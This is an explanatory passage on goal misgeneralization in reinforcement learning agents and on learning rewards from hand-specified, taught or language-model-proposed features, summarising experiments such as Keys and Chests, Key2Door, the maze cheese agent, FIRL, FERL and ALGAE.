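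The agent had no reason to behave differently in the training mazes, where chests were plentiful. Nearly every key soon opened a chest, so the number of keys the agent collected largely determined its reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may also have learned to pursue keys because they give more frequent feedback than opened chests.

This behaviour doesn't prove that the agent values keys for their own sake. Picking up every key was always right in training, so the agent never had to calculate how many it needed. An agent that cannot compare the number of keys with the number of chests would behave in much the same way as one that values keys. Langosco and colleagues present key collecting as a plausible description of what the agent pursues, and accept that other descriptions may fit.

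In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured how often training must include mazes that reveal the difference between collecting keys and opening chests. Their usual mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their revealing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were revealing. The proportion needed varies between tasks. In CoinRun, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels.

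Rare revealing examples may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training mazes are revealing. An agent that fails all of those mazes and is perfect in the rest has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best can produce that agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied training methods that seek out mazes where the agent has high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

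$$\text{regret}(\pi, \text{maze}) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \text{maze}) - V(\pi, \text{maze})$$

An agent that wastes time on useless keys has high regret in the mazes that reveal this, so the method trains it on more of those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its performance in any new mix of these mazes is within that same margin of the best possible.

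In practice, the method needs a good estimate of regret. ACCEL, one version of it, stores high-regret mazes and makes small changes to them. When the researchers computed the best possible return exactly, ACCEL avoided the problem at every non-zero proportion of revealing mazes they tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When they instead used the highest return seen so far in each maze, ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a maze but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, so the estimate gives no reason to train on that maze again.

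### An agent that ignores the key

The agent in Keys and Chests had to find the keys and chests in its observation. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies a task, Key2Door, in which perception can't be the problem because the agent receives only its location in a corridor, numbered from 0 to 6, and whether it has the key. It must fetch the key from one end and take it to the door at the other. The reward for reaching the door is 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01.

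During training, the agent always starts at location 2. Once it has learned the right route, it approaches the door only after fetching the key, so it can choose the right action from its location alone. If it then starts at location 6, beside the door, it tries to go through without the key. This is called *policy confounding* because the agent's own policy creates the correlation between its location and having the key.

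Whether the agent learns to ignore the key depends partly on a detail of the training algorithm. Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely according to a score. This score can be the action value $Q$ or the advantage. If the agent estimates the average value from location alone, the advantage is

$$A(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(\text{location}).$$

The table gives Suau's scores for moving right at location 6 under three policies, which differ in how often they choose the best action.

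| Best action chosen | Has the key at location 6 | $Q$ with key | Advantage with key | $Q$ without key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

When the score is $Q$, every success with the key strongly reinforces moving right, but attempts without the key score 0, which doesn't discourage moving right. If the score is the advantage instead, routine successes hardly change the policy, and each rare attempt without the key strongly discourages another. Training on the advantage therefore puts more pressure on the agent to attend to the key.

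The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. In Key2Door and two other small gridworlds, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original task and a version that forced them off their usual route. Agents trained on action values did poorly in the altered version. So did agents trained with normalised advantages, because rescaling the advantages in each batch removes the effect. Most implementations of PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, include this rescaling. Suau designed the study around environments known to expose the problem and draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

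Suau checked directly whether an agent used the key by comparing its action probabilities at each location with and without the key. Unlike a probe score, a large difference is causal evidence that the key affects what the agent does, because only one input changes.

### Choosing between unfamiliar objects

Each of these tests compares two explanations chosen in advance. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead measured each agent's preferences over many objects. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Some training mazes also contained a distractor object that did not affect the reward.

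Each test maze contained two objects, drawn from a set of 24 that included some with shapes no agent had seen in training. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each agent with each of the 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

They then tested whether a single score for each object could explain an agent's choices, using the same Boltzmann-rational form as the pairwise comparisons in Bayesian REX. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in training required agents to be consistent about pairs of objects. However, a network that simply moves towards whatever best matches a learned visual pattern could produce the same kind of ranking, so this result does not show that the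 agents weigh their options.

Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any trained colour or shape, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

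Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite tendency. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape in their experiment to a known bias of convolutional networks, but the two results together suggest that the objects and training conditions also matter, and that knowing the reward came from a yellow line isn't enough to predict which of the line's features an agent will follow.

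### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from the goals an agent had trained on. Their model describes each object with ten hand-specified features, one for each colour and shape, and gives it a value of $\theta^\top\phi$. Training on a goal changes the weights of its features until its value reaches a target $c$. If all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, the change is

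$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{c - \theta^\top\phi_{\text{goal}}}{\lVert\phi_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2}\,\phi_{\text{goal}}.$$

For example, let $c = 1$, start with weights of zero, and train first on a red diamond and then on a red cross:

1. The red diamond starts with a value of 0. Training raises the weights for "red" and "diamond" to 0.5 each.
2. The red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.5, so "red" rises to 0.75 and "cross" to 0.25.

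An agent trained only on red crosses would have a weight of 0.5 for "cross". Earlier training on another red object therefore makes the agent value crosses less. The weight for "diamond" stays at 0.5, although diamonds no longer bring any reward.

The trained agents behaved similarly. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When both goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. The full model adds a matrix that represents how strongly each feature affects learning and how training on one feature changes the value of another.

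To measure the fit, Brown and Young used the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes:

| Prediction | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage used | 0.204 |
| Full training history used | 0.151 |
| Ten feature weights fitted to each agent's choices | 0.125 |
| A separate value for each object fitted to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

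Ten feature weights fitted to each agent give about 88% of the improvement over a uniform guess that separate object values give. Colour and shape are therefore nearly enough to express the agents' preferences in this environment, partly because the researchers built the objects from those features.

Predictions from the full training history achieve about 79% of that improvement, and they are nearly as accurate for new agents. Holding out a quarter of the training histories raised the divergence only from 0.151 to 0.153. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of two-stage agents, with a divergence of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a uniform guess. A version that ignored the order of the goals had a divergence of 0.153 on the full dataset, so order mattered less than it might seem from the examples.

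The model was less impressive at predicting which of two objects an agent would reach more often. When Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the model was right 79.03% of the time, even though they had fitted it to these same agents. For most training histories, they trained only one agent, with a single random seed, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the errors.

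### Looking for the cheese inside a maze agent

Predicting an agent's behaviour correctly does not reveal how its network produces that behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network of one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the agent controlled a mouse and earned a reward for reaching cheese, which was always in the 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

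Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner, using about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two separated at some square. A model with three distances as inputs was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps to reach it. This suggests that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent pursue it.

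They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. They looked at the activations for different cheese positions and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, though so far this was only a correlation.

To test whether these channels affect the agent's choices, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action where the routes separated changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place replacements serve as a control, because replacing activations can disturb a network even if they carry no information about the cheese. The changes in that 11% also suggest that the channels carry other information that affects the agent.

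They could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers measured this control as the geometric mean of the agent's probability, at each step, of following the direct path to the chosen square. Over all squares in 13×13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had these probabilities, the agent would follow a full ten-step path about 1.3% or 2.6% of the time, respectively.

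Editing the channels gave only partial control over the agent. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese redirected it more effectively than editing the channels did. Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The experiment supports the claim that these channels carry information about the cheese and that changing this information changes where the agent goes, but it does not establish that the goal is stored in them.

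Different parts of an agent can also reflect different goals. PPO trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to states near the end of the level, and that the presence of the coin made no clear difference. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got that far. The critic's values would suggest that the goal was the wall, while the agent's behaviour fits a goal of moving right.

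### A language model that picks up a useless key

A language model has associations with keys and doors before it enters a gridworld. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on grids based on MiniGrid. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token (a unit of text the model processes) for each cell, and could reason before each move.

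When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of them, so the success rate alone would hardly reveal that the model was picking up a useless key.

Of the agent's moves that did not follow a shortest path to the goal, 75% went towards the key, though about half of all moves on an open grid bring the agent closer to any given cell. Another test offered two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about 50% if it had no preference between the routes. It also reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without a key.

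Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress the association. This cause would differ from the one in Keys and Chests, where the agent's own rewards had made keys useful. The experiment shows that the model sometimes takes useless keys, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

### Decoding the model's map

Arghal and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. They trained a probe to predict, from a set of activations and the coordinates of one cell, whether that cell was a wall, open space, the agent, the goal or padding outside the grid. Running the probe on every cell produced a map.

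Before the model began to reason, a small neural network probe classified up to 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe in the same setting. The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, often marking several neighbouring cells for each. Even on the largest grids, the best guess for either position was on average less than two steps from the true one. The maps were less accurate for walls. Imprecise positions are a problem for features such as "the agent is on the goal square", because the reward depends on one exact cell.

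After the model reasoned, map accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, but another probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.49%. The model may need less information about the grid once it has decided what to do, so a probe's result can depend on when researchers take the activations.

The decoded maps can help test whether a poor move comes from a mistaken view of the grid. Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many errors come from inaccurate representations rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

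However, the model's moves matched the best moves on the real grid more often than those on the decoded maps, so the maps do not explain its behaviour better overall. The match with the decoded maps improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct. In the most maze-like grids, where fewer moves can be correct by chance, the decoded map accounted for only 37.4% of the errors.

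A causal test gave weaker results than the one on the maze agent. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of action changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the action. Replacing a single layer's activations at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect. The researchers therefore did not show that the model used the map at those tokens, although it was readable there. The information may be spread across so many layers that changing one is not enough.

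### Finding features without naming them first

The probes for GPT-OSS-20B could find only the five kinds of cell that the researchers had named, and Mini and colleagues were already looking for the cheese. A *sparse autoencoder* searches for features without labels. It applies self-supervised reconstruction to a network's activations instead of to observations. If $h$ is an activation vector, $z$ a list of non-negative features and $D$ a decoder matrix, a common form of the loss is

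$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\right].$$

The second term encourages the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time, in the hope that each will have a clear meaning.

This approach has an advantage over reconstructing images. A key may cover only a few pixels but take up a much larger share of the activations in an agent that has learned to use keys. Training the agent with reward can therefore make the key easier for the autoencoder to find, even though the autoencoder never receives the reward.

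Rare features are still at a disadvantage. Suppose a property adds a vector of length $m$ to the activations in a fraction $p$ of frames, in a direction that nothing else uses. If the columns of $D$ have length 1 and $m$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, giving the property its own feature reduces the loss by

$$p\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, encoding a key that the agent holds in 1% of frames, with $m = 1$, reduces the loss by 0.0081. Encoding a weaker signal, with $m = 0.3$, that appears in half the frames reduces it by 0.02. An autoencoder with room for only one more feature would therefore learn the weaker signal, even if it had no effect on the agent's actions.

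Researchers must work out what each feature represents. In Key2Door, for example, a feature that is active whenever the agent holds the key might represent the key, or only the part of the grid where the agent usually has it. To tell which, researchers need frames in which the agent is in that part of the grid without the key. To find out whether the agent uses the feature, they would then have to change it and see whether the agent acts differently.

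## Hand-specified feature functions as a substitute

The designer of a hand-written feature chooses what it represents, so nobody has to work that out later. The designer can also include facts about people that no self-supervised objective could find, as Shah and colleagues did when they gave each door in the vase room its own entry. But a demonstrator may care about something the designer left out.

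### A feature function for DoorKey

A short feature function for DoorKey could be

$$\phi(s) = \big(\mathbb{1}[\text{on the goal square}],\ \mathbb{1}[\text{key in hand}],\ \mathbb{1}[\text{door open}],\ 1\big).$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last entry is 1 in every state, so its weight is the penalty for each step.

These entries determine which states can have different rewards. Two states with the same entries for the goal, the key and the door have the same reward under every $\theta$, wherever the agent stands. The scale of the entries also affects how large the weights must be. Opening the door changes its entry from 0 to 1, so a weight of 1 is enough to make the door matter. It needed a weight of 100 when its code was close to that of an empty cell. The author has left out the agent's heading, its exact position and the place where it drops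 the key, assuming that no demonstrator cares about them.

In return, $\theta$ has only four weights. An 8×8 grid with 12 cells in the first room and 18 in the second has about 200 states, even if the agent never drops the key. A feature function with one entry per state would therefore need about 200 weights, and a short demonstration would leave most of them undetermined because it visits only a few of the states.

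With four weights, a few well-chosen demonstrations can go a long way. Fix the weight on the goal at 1 and the price of a step at 0.01, and let $k$ be the unknown weight on holding the key. Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the best route, and use two grids that have a key but no door:

1. The goal is 8 steps away. A route that also collects the key takes 12 steps, with the key in hand for the last 6. The demonstrator goes straight to the goal. The direct route earns $1 - 0.08$ and the other earns $1 - 0.12 + 6k$, so $k$ is at most about 0.0067.
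2. The demonstrator starts with the key in hand, 6 steps from the goal, and carries it all the way. Getting rid of it would mean turning aside, dropping it and turning back, for a total of 9 steps with the key in hand after only the first. Carrying it earns $1 - 0.06 + 6k$ and dropping it earns $1 - 0.09 + k$, so $k$ is at least −0.006.

Holding the key for one step is therefore worth less than 1% of reaching the goal. DoorKey itself could not show this as directly, because every successful route there needs the key. Similar demonstrations would narrow down the weight on the door. A demonstrator who makes mistakes would have to repeat each demonstration several times.

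### Engineered features in Frostbite and robotics

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning agent, played substantially better when given simple, hand-engineered representations of the game's objects.

A network could in principle learn to recognise the objects from the pixels, so the gain probably came from having the information in a convenient form. Because the reward still came from the game's score, the experiment supports hand-made features as an input for choosing actions but does not test them for specifying a goal.

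Learned features can sometimes do as well as hand-specified ones. In *Representation Matters*, Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to lift, stack and push blocks. One agent used a hand-made colour detector, which computes the average position and spread of the pixels of each chosen colour. Others used frozen self-supervised encoders: a VAE; MONet, which divides an image into objects; and Transporter, which finds keypoints on moving objects. Agents that learned directly from pixels did poorly on all three tasks in the time allowed, but agents with the self-supervised encoders often performed nearly as well as agents that received the simulator's state.

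Wulfmeier and colleagues gave the encoders favourable training data by collecting it with an agent that had already trained on the stacking task. In the most compressed version, which allowed only two features, they also picked the two most relevant to the task for MONet, Transporter and the colour detector, and the agents learned to lift the block fairly quickly. A VAE with two features failed because its code mixes everything together, so nobody could pick out the useful part. When an encoder gives each object its own features, a person can select the relevant ones instead of specifying them by hand.

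### What a missing feature does to the fit

Suppose a demonstrator takes 16 steps to fetch a key that is 10 steps away. If $\phi$ contains only path length and each step costs 1, the Boltzmann-rational model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{detour})}{P(\text{direct})} = \frac{e^{-16\beta}}{e^{-10\beta}} = e^{-6\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this ratio is about 0.0025, or one detour for every 400 direct trips. The observer can make the detour more probable only by lowering $\beta$. If these are the only two routes, the detour's probability is highest at one half, when $\beta = 0$, so the best explanation that $\phi$ allows is that the demonstrator chose at random.

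If four steps of the direct route go through water, and each adds 3 to the demonstrator's cost, the direct route costs $10 + 4 \times 3 = 22$ and the detour still costs 16. With an entry for water in $\phi$, the detour is $e^{6\beta}$ times as likely as the direct route, or about 400 times at $\beta = 1$. Ten such detours in a row have a probability of about 0.98 under this model and 0.001 under the random one.

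A low estimate of $\beta$ can therefore be a sign that $\phi$ lacks something, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Theirs infers a joint distribution $b(\theta, \beta)$ and raises a warning if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$ for every possible $\theta$:

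$$\arg\max_\beta\, b(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

$\theta$ is restricted to vectors of length 1 because only the product of $\theta$ and $\beta$ affects the predictions. Without this restriction, a low $\beta$ would mean nothing. After a warning, the robot can stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input.

This lets an observer partially check $\phi$ without knowing the true reward. The same check applies to learned features, which can also lack what a person cares about, as Bobu and colleagues point out.

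### Testing the warning on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's $\phi$ had three hand-specified entries: the sum of squared speeds, the distance from the table, and how far the cup came inside a set radius around the laptop. The results varied with what the people were trying to show:

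- **Keep away from the laptop.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ for the correct weights. The robot also found the correct weights from all 12 together, but the most probable $\beta$ was about 1, compared with about 100 for one good demonstration, because two people had passed too close to the laptop.
- **Keep away from your own body.** $\phi$ had no entry for this. The robot found all the weight vectors about equally likely, with $\beta$ at its lowest values, so the warning worked.
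- **Keep away from your own body, from a different starting position.** Some of the routes now avoided the laptop as well. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.
- **Keep the cup close to the table.** $\phi$ adds up the distance at every step, so the best route drops to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which made a single demonstration look noisy even though $\phi$ had the right entry. The robot recovered the correct weights from all 12 demonstrations.

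The laptop failure is the most serious because the robot was confident and wrong. The same thing would happen in the detour example if the direct route crossed both a carpet and the water, and $\phi$ had an entry only for the carpet. The observer would conclude that the demonstrator disliked carpets, and $\beta$ would be high. Only a demonstration in which the carpet and the water appear separately could correct this.

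A low $\beta$ is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the demonstrator is careless or that a feature is missing. Repeated demonstrations can help distinguish the two. Someone who chose between the two routes by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the detour ten times in a row, so a consistent detour suggests a missing feature.

Adding more features does not solve the problem of detecting a missing one. Bobu and colleagues note that a more expressive $\phi$ is more likely to explain any one input fairly well, even if the true reason for the input is not among its features, so a robot would need much more input to notice that a feature is missing. A $\phi$ with few features is more likely to omit a relevant one, but the omission is easier to detect.

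They also used $\beta$ to decide how much a robot should learn when someone pushes it in the middle of a task. Let $u$ be the push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is then

$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2}.$$

Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so $u$ is close to $u^*$ and $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may also move it down slightly, but a much smaller push would have lowered it by the same amount, so $\hat\beta$ is low. For example, if $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is 10, $\hat\beta$ is one-ninth as large when $\lVert u^* \rVert^2$ is 1 as when it is 9.

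In a study with 12 people, a robot that always treated the pushes as reliable updated the wrong preferences when $\phi$ lacked the relevant feature. Estimating $\beta$ significantly reduced the resulting error, and made no significant difference when $\phi$ had the right feature. However, it only kept the robot from learning a false preference and did not enable it to learn the missing one.

### Building features from simple components

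One way to reduce the risk of omitting a relevant feature is to supply many simple components and let an algorithm combine them. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduces such an algorithm, FIRL. It takes demonstrations and a large collection of components, many of them irrelevant, and returns a reward and a set of features. Each feature is a logical combination of components, such as "driving fast and near a police car".

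A weighted sum of the original components often can't represent the reward. Suppose a driver gets 1 for driving fast when no police are near, −1 for driving fast near police, and 0 for driving slowly. Driving slowly near police gives 0, so "police near" must have a weight of 0, but then driving fast would be worth the same with and without police. Adding the combined feature "fast and police near" solves this, with weights of 1 on "fast" and −2 on the combination.

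Listing every combination in advance is impractical. Each yes-or-no component can be required to be true, required to be false, or left out, so 20 components give $3^{20}$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. FIRL builds only combinations that help explain the demonstrations.

Levine, Popović and Koltun tested FIRL on a simulated motorway with two expert drivers. The "lawful" driver did not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" driver sped except near police cars. The table compares FIRL with earlier methods. Maximum margin planning (MMP) uses the components as they are. MMPBoost uses decision trees to add features, and the version shown started from one speed component that the researchers knew to be relevant.

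| Method | Lawful, actions mispredicted | Lawful, average speed | Outlaw, actions mispredicted | Outlaw, average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.410 | 0% | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.314 | 24.2% | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, started from speed | 24.1% | 2.410 | 24.8% | 2.538 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 1.068 | 27.2% | 1.056 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.053 | 41.4% | 1.053 |

MMP failed to handle the irrelevant components, and its car soon slowed to the lowest speed. MMPBoost exactly matched the lawful expert's average speed, but in videos its car sometimes sped in the right lane. FIRL reproduced each driver's habits more faithfully but still mispredicted almost a quarter of the actions.

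FIRL could also construct a feature for Alice's purple door without anyone naming the door. With one component for each row and one for each column, "row 3 and column 5" picks out a single cell, so a 16×16 grid would need 32 components instead of 256. But someone must still supply components that can express the goal, and FIRL, as published, needs a discrete set of states. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), a follow-up by the same three researchers, learns a nonlinear reward over the supplied features and estimates how relevant each one is.

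### Teaching one feature at a time

The main objection to hand-written features is that nobody can list every relevant feature of most real tasks in advance, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. Deep inverse reinforcement learning avoids the list by training a network to compute the reward from the raw state, but many different networks can fit the same few demonstrations. For instance, a robot that watches someone carry a cup around a laptop could conclude that the person likes curved paths.

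Their reply is to teach the features separately and learn the weights afterwards. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had introduced the method in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, or FERL. It starts with an incomplete $\phi$ and a person who corrects the robot:

1. The robot estimates $\beta$ from the correction. If the estimate is high enough, the robot updates $\theta$ and carries on.
2. If the estimate is too low, the robot asks for *feature traces*. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop outwards.
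3. A small neural network learns a feature that decreases along every trace, with similar values at all the starting points and similar values at all the end points.
4. The robot adds the new feature to $\phi$ and uses the original correction to set its weight.

The network learns from pairs of states, with the same kind of formula that Bayesian REX uses to compare demonstrations. If one state comes before another in a trace, training raises the probability that the earlier state has the higher feature value. A trace in the experiments had 39 states on average, which gives $39 \times 38 / 2 = 741$ pairs. Ten traces give 7,410, plus 90 pairs of starting points or end points that should match. The pairs overlap heavily, so they give less information than 7,500 independent comparisons, but the person only has to move the arm ten times.

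Traces can supply information missing from the observations of the vase room. If Alice starts at the purple door and walks away in several directions, the network could learn a feature that is highest at the door, even though the door looks and works like any other cell. The traces need to cover different directions because, if she only walked east, a feature that increased towards the west would fit equally well.

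### How much human input FERL saves

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning on three tasks with a robot arm. In each task, the true reward depended on one known feature and one missing feature, and $\phi$ also contained an irrelevant one. Deep inverse reinforcement learning also received the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than FERL's traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one in all three tasks at every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Its error fell steadily as the data increased, while the other method's error did not. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that much more data might remove this weakness.

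They then asked 12 people who did not know the method to teach three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. The quality of the resulting features was much closer to that of expert-taught features than to that of an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features were also more accurate than rewards that deep inverse reinforcement learning inferred from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. However, experts provided the corrections that set FERL's weights in this comparison, and all 12 people had a technical background.

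These results support the claim that teaching features separately needs less data, at least when the reward depends on two features and the person knows which one is missing. At the same rate, a reward with 20 unfamiliar features would need about 200 traces. The most complex feature, which penalised moving between two objects as well as hitting them, needed extra labels and was learned less accurately. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* reports that FERL usually still did better when the person had to teach every feature from scratch, but the results were less clear for features that novices had taught in simulation.

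Some hand design also remained. The network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers trained each feature on only positions or only orientations, so they had to decide in advance which type of input was relevant.

### Features proposed by a language model

A language model can suggest missing features and write the code for them, which saves the person from having to teach them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a method called ALGAE, presented in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, that uses GPT-4o in this way. It starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal, and repeats these steps:

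1. Fit $\theta$ to the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, and find the best route under the resulting reward.
2. Give the language model this route, a human demonstration and a description of the scene, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
3. Ask the model for code that computes the feature, add it to $\phi$, and fit $\theta$ again.

In the detour example, the model would receive a 10-step route through water and a 16-step route around it. If the description mentioned the water, "distance to water" would be a natural suggestion.

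The experiments included 5×5 gridworlds, where the agent had to avoid a stove, avoid lava, or go to water, and a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. The next table gives the average reward when the goal moved, on a scale from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best. In "description only", the language model proposed all the features at once without seeing a demonstration, and inverse reinforcement learning then set the weights. In "features and weights", the model also proposed the weights.

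| Missing feature | ALGAE | Description only | Features and weights | Raw state | Random route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Lava | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Water | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
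| Distance from person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Rewards learned from the raw state did about as badly as random routes, which again shows that a few demonstrations determine little without a short list of features. The two methods that used only a description did better, but they tended to add many irrelevant features. Comparing a demonstration with the robot's own best route helped ALGAE avoid this. ALGAE had the best average score for every missing feature except distance from the person, where it scored nearly the same as the model that also chose the weights.

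Peng and colleagues also tested ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations for each of three household tasks. ALGAE outperformed the method in which the model chose both features and weights by a wider margin than in simulation. The real rooms contained more clutter, and that method's features included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene.

In the simulated experiments, ALGAE's stopping test compared routes using the true features, including the ones the method was supposed to find. An observer would not usually have those features and would need another test, such as asking the demonstrator or checking whether $\beta$ is still low. The prompts also supplied useful distinctions, including the type, colour and position of each object in the gridworlds and, for the arm, the fact that a fragile cup was at risk of slipping.

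Newer language models may suggest better features than GPT-4o did, but their suggestions are still guesses about what a particular person cares about. Peng and colleagues note that the method works only when the model's expectations match the behaviour the person wants. A model would easily suggest that someone is avoiding lava, but if Alice always stops at one unmarked patch of floor, the scene description contains no object for the model to name, and it may suggest the distance to a nearby object instead.
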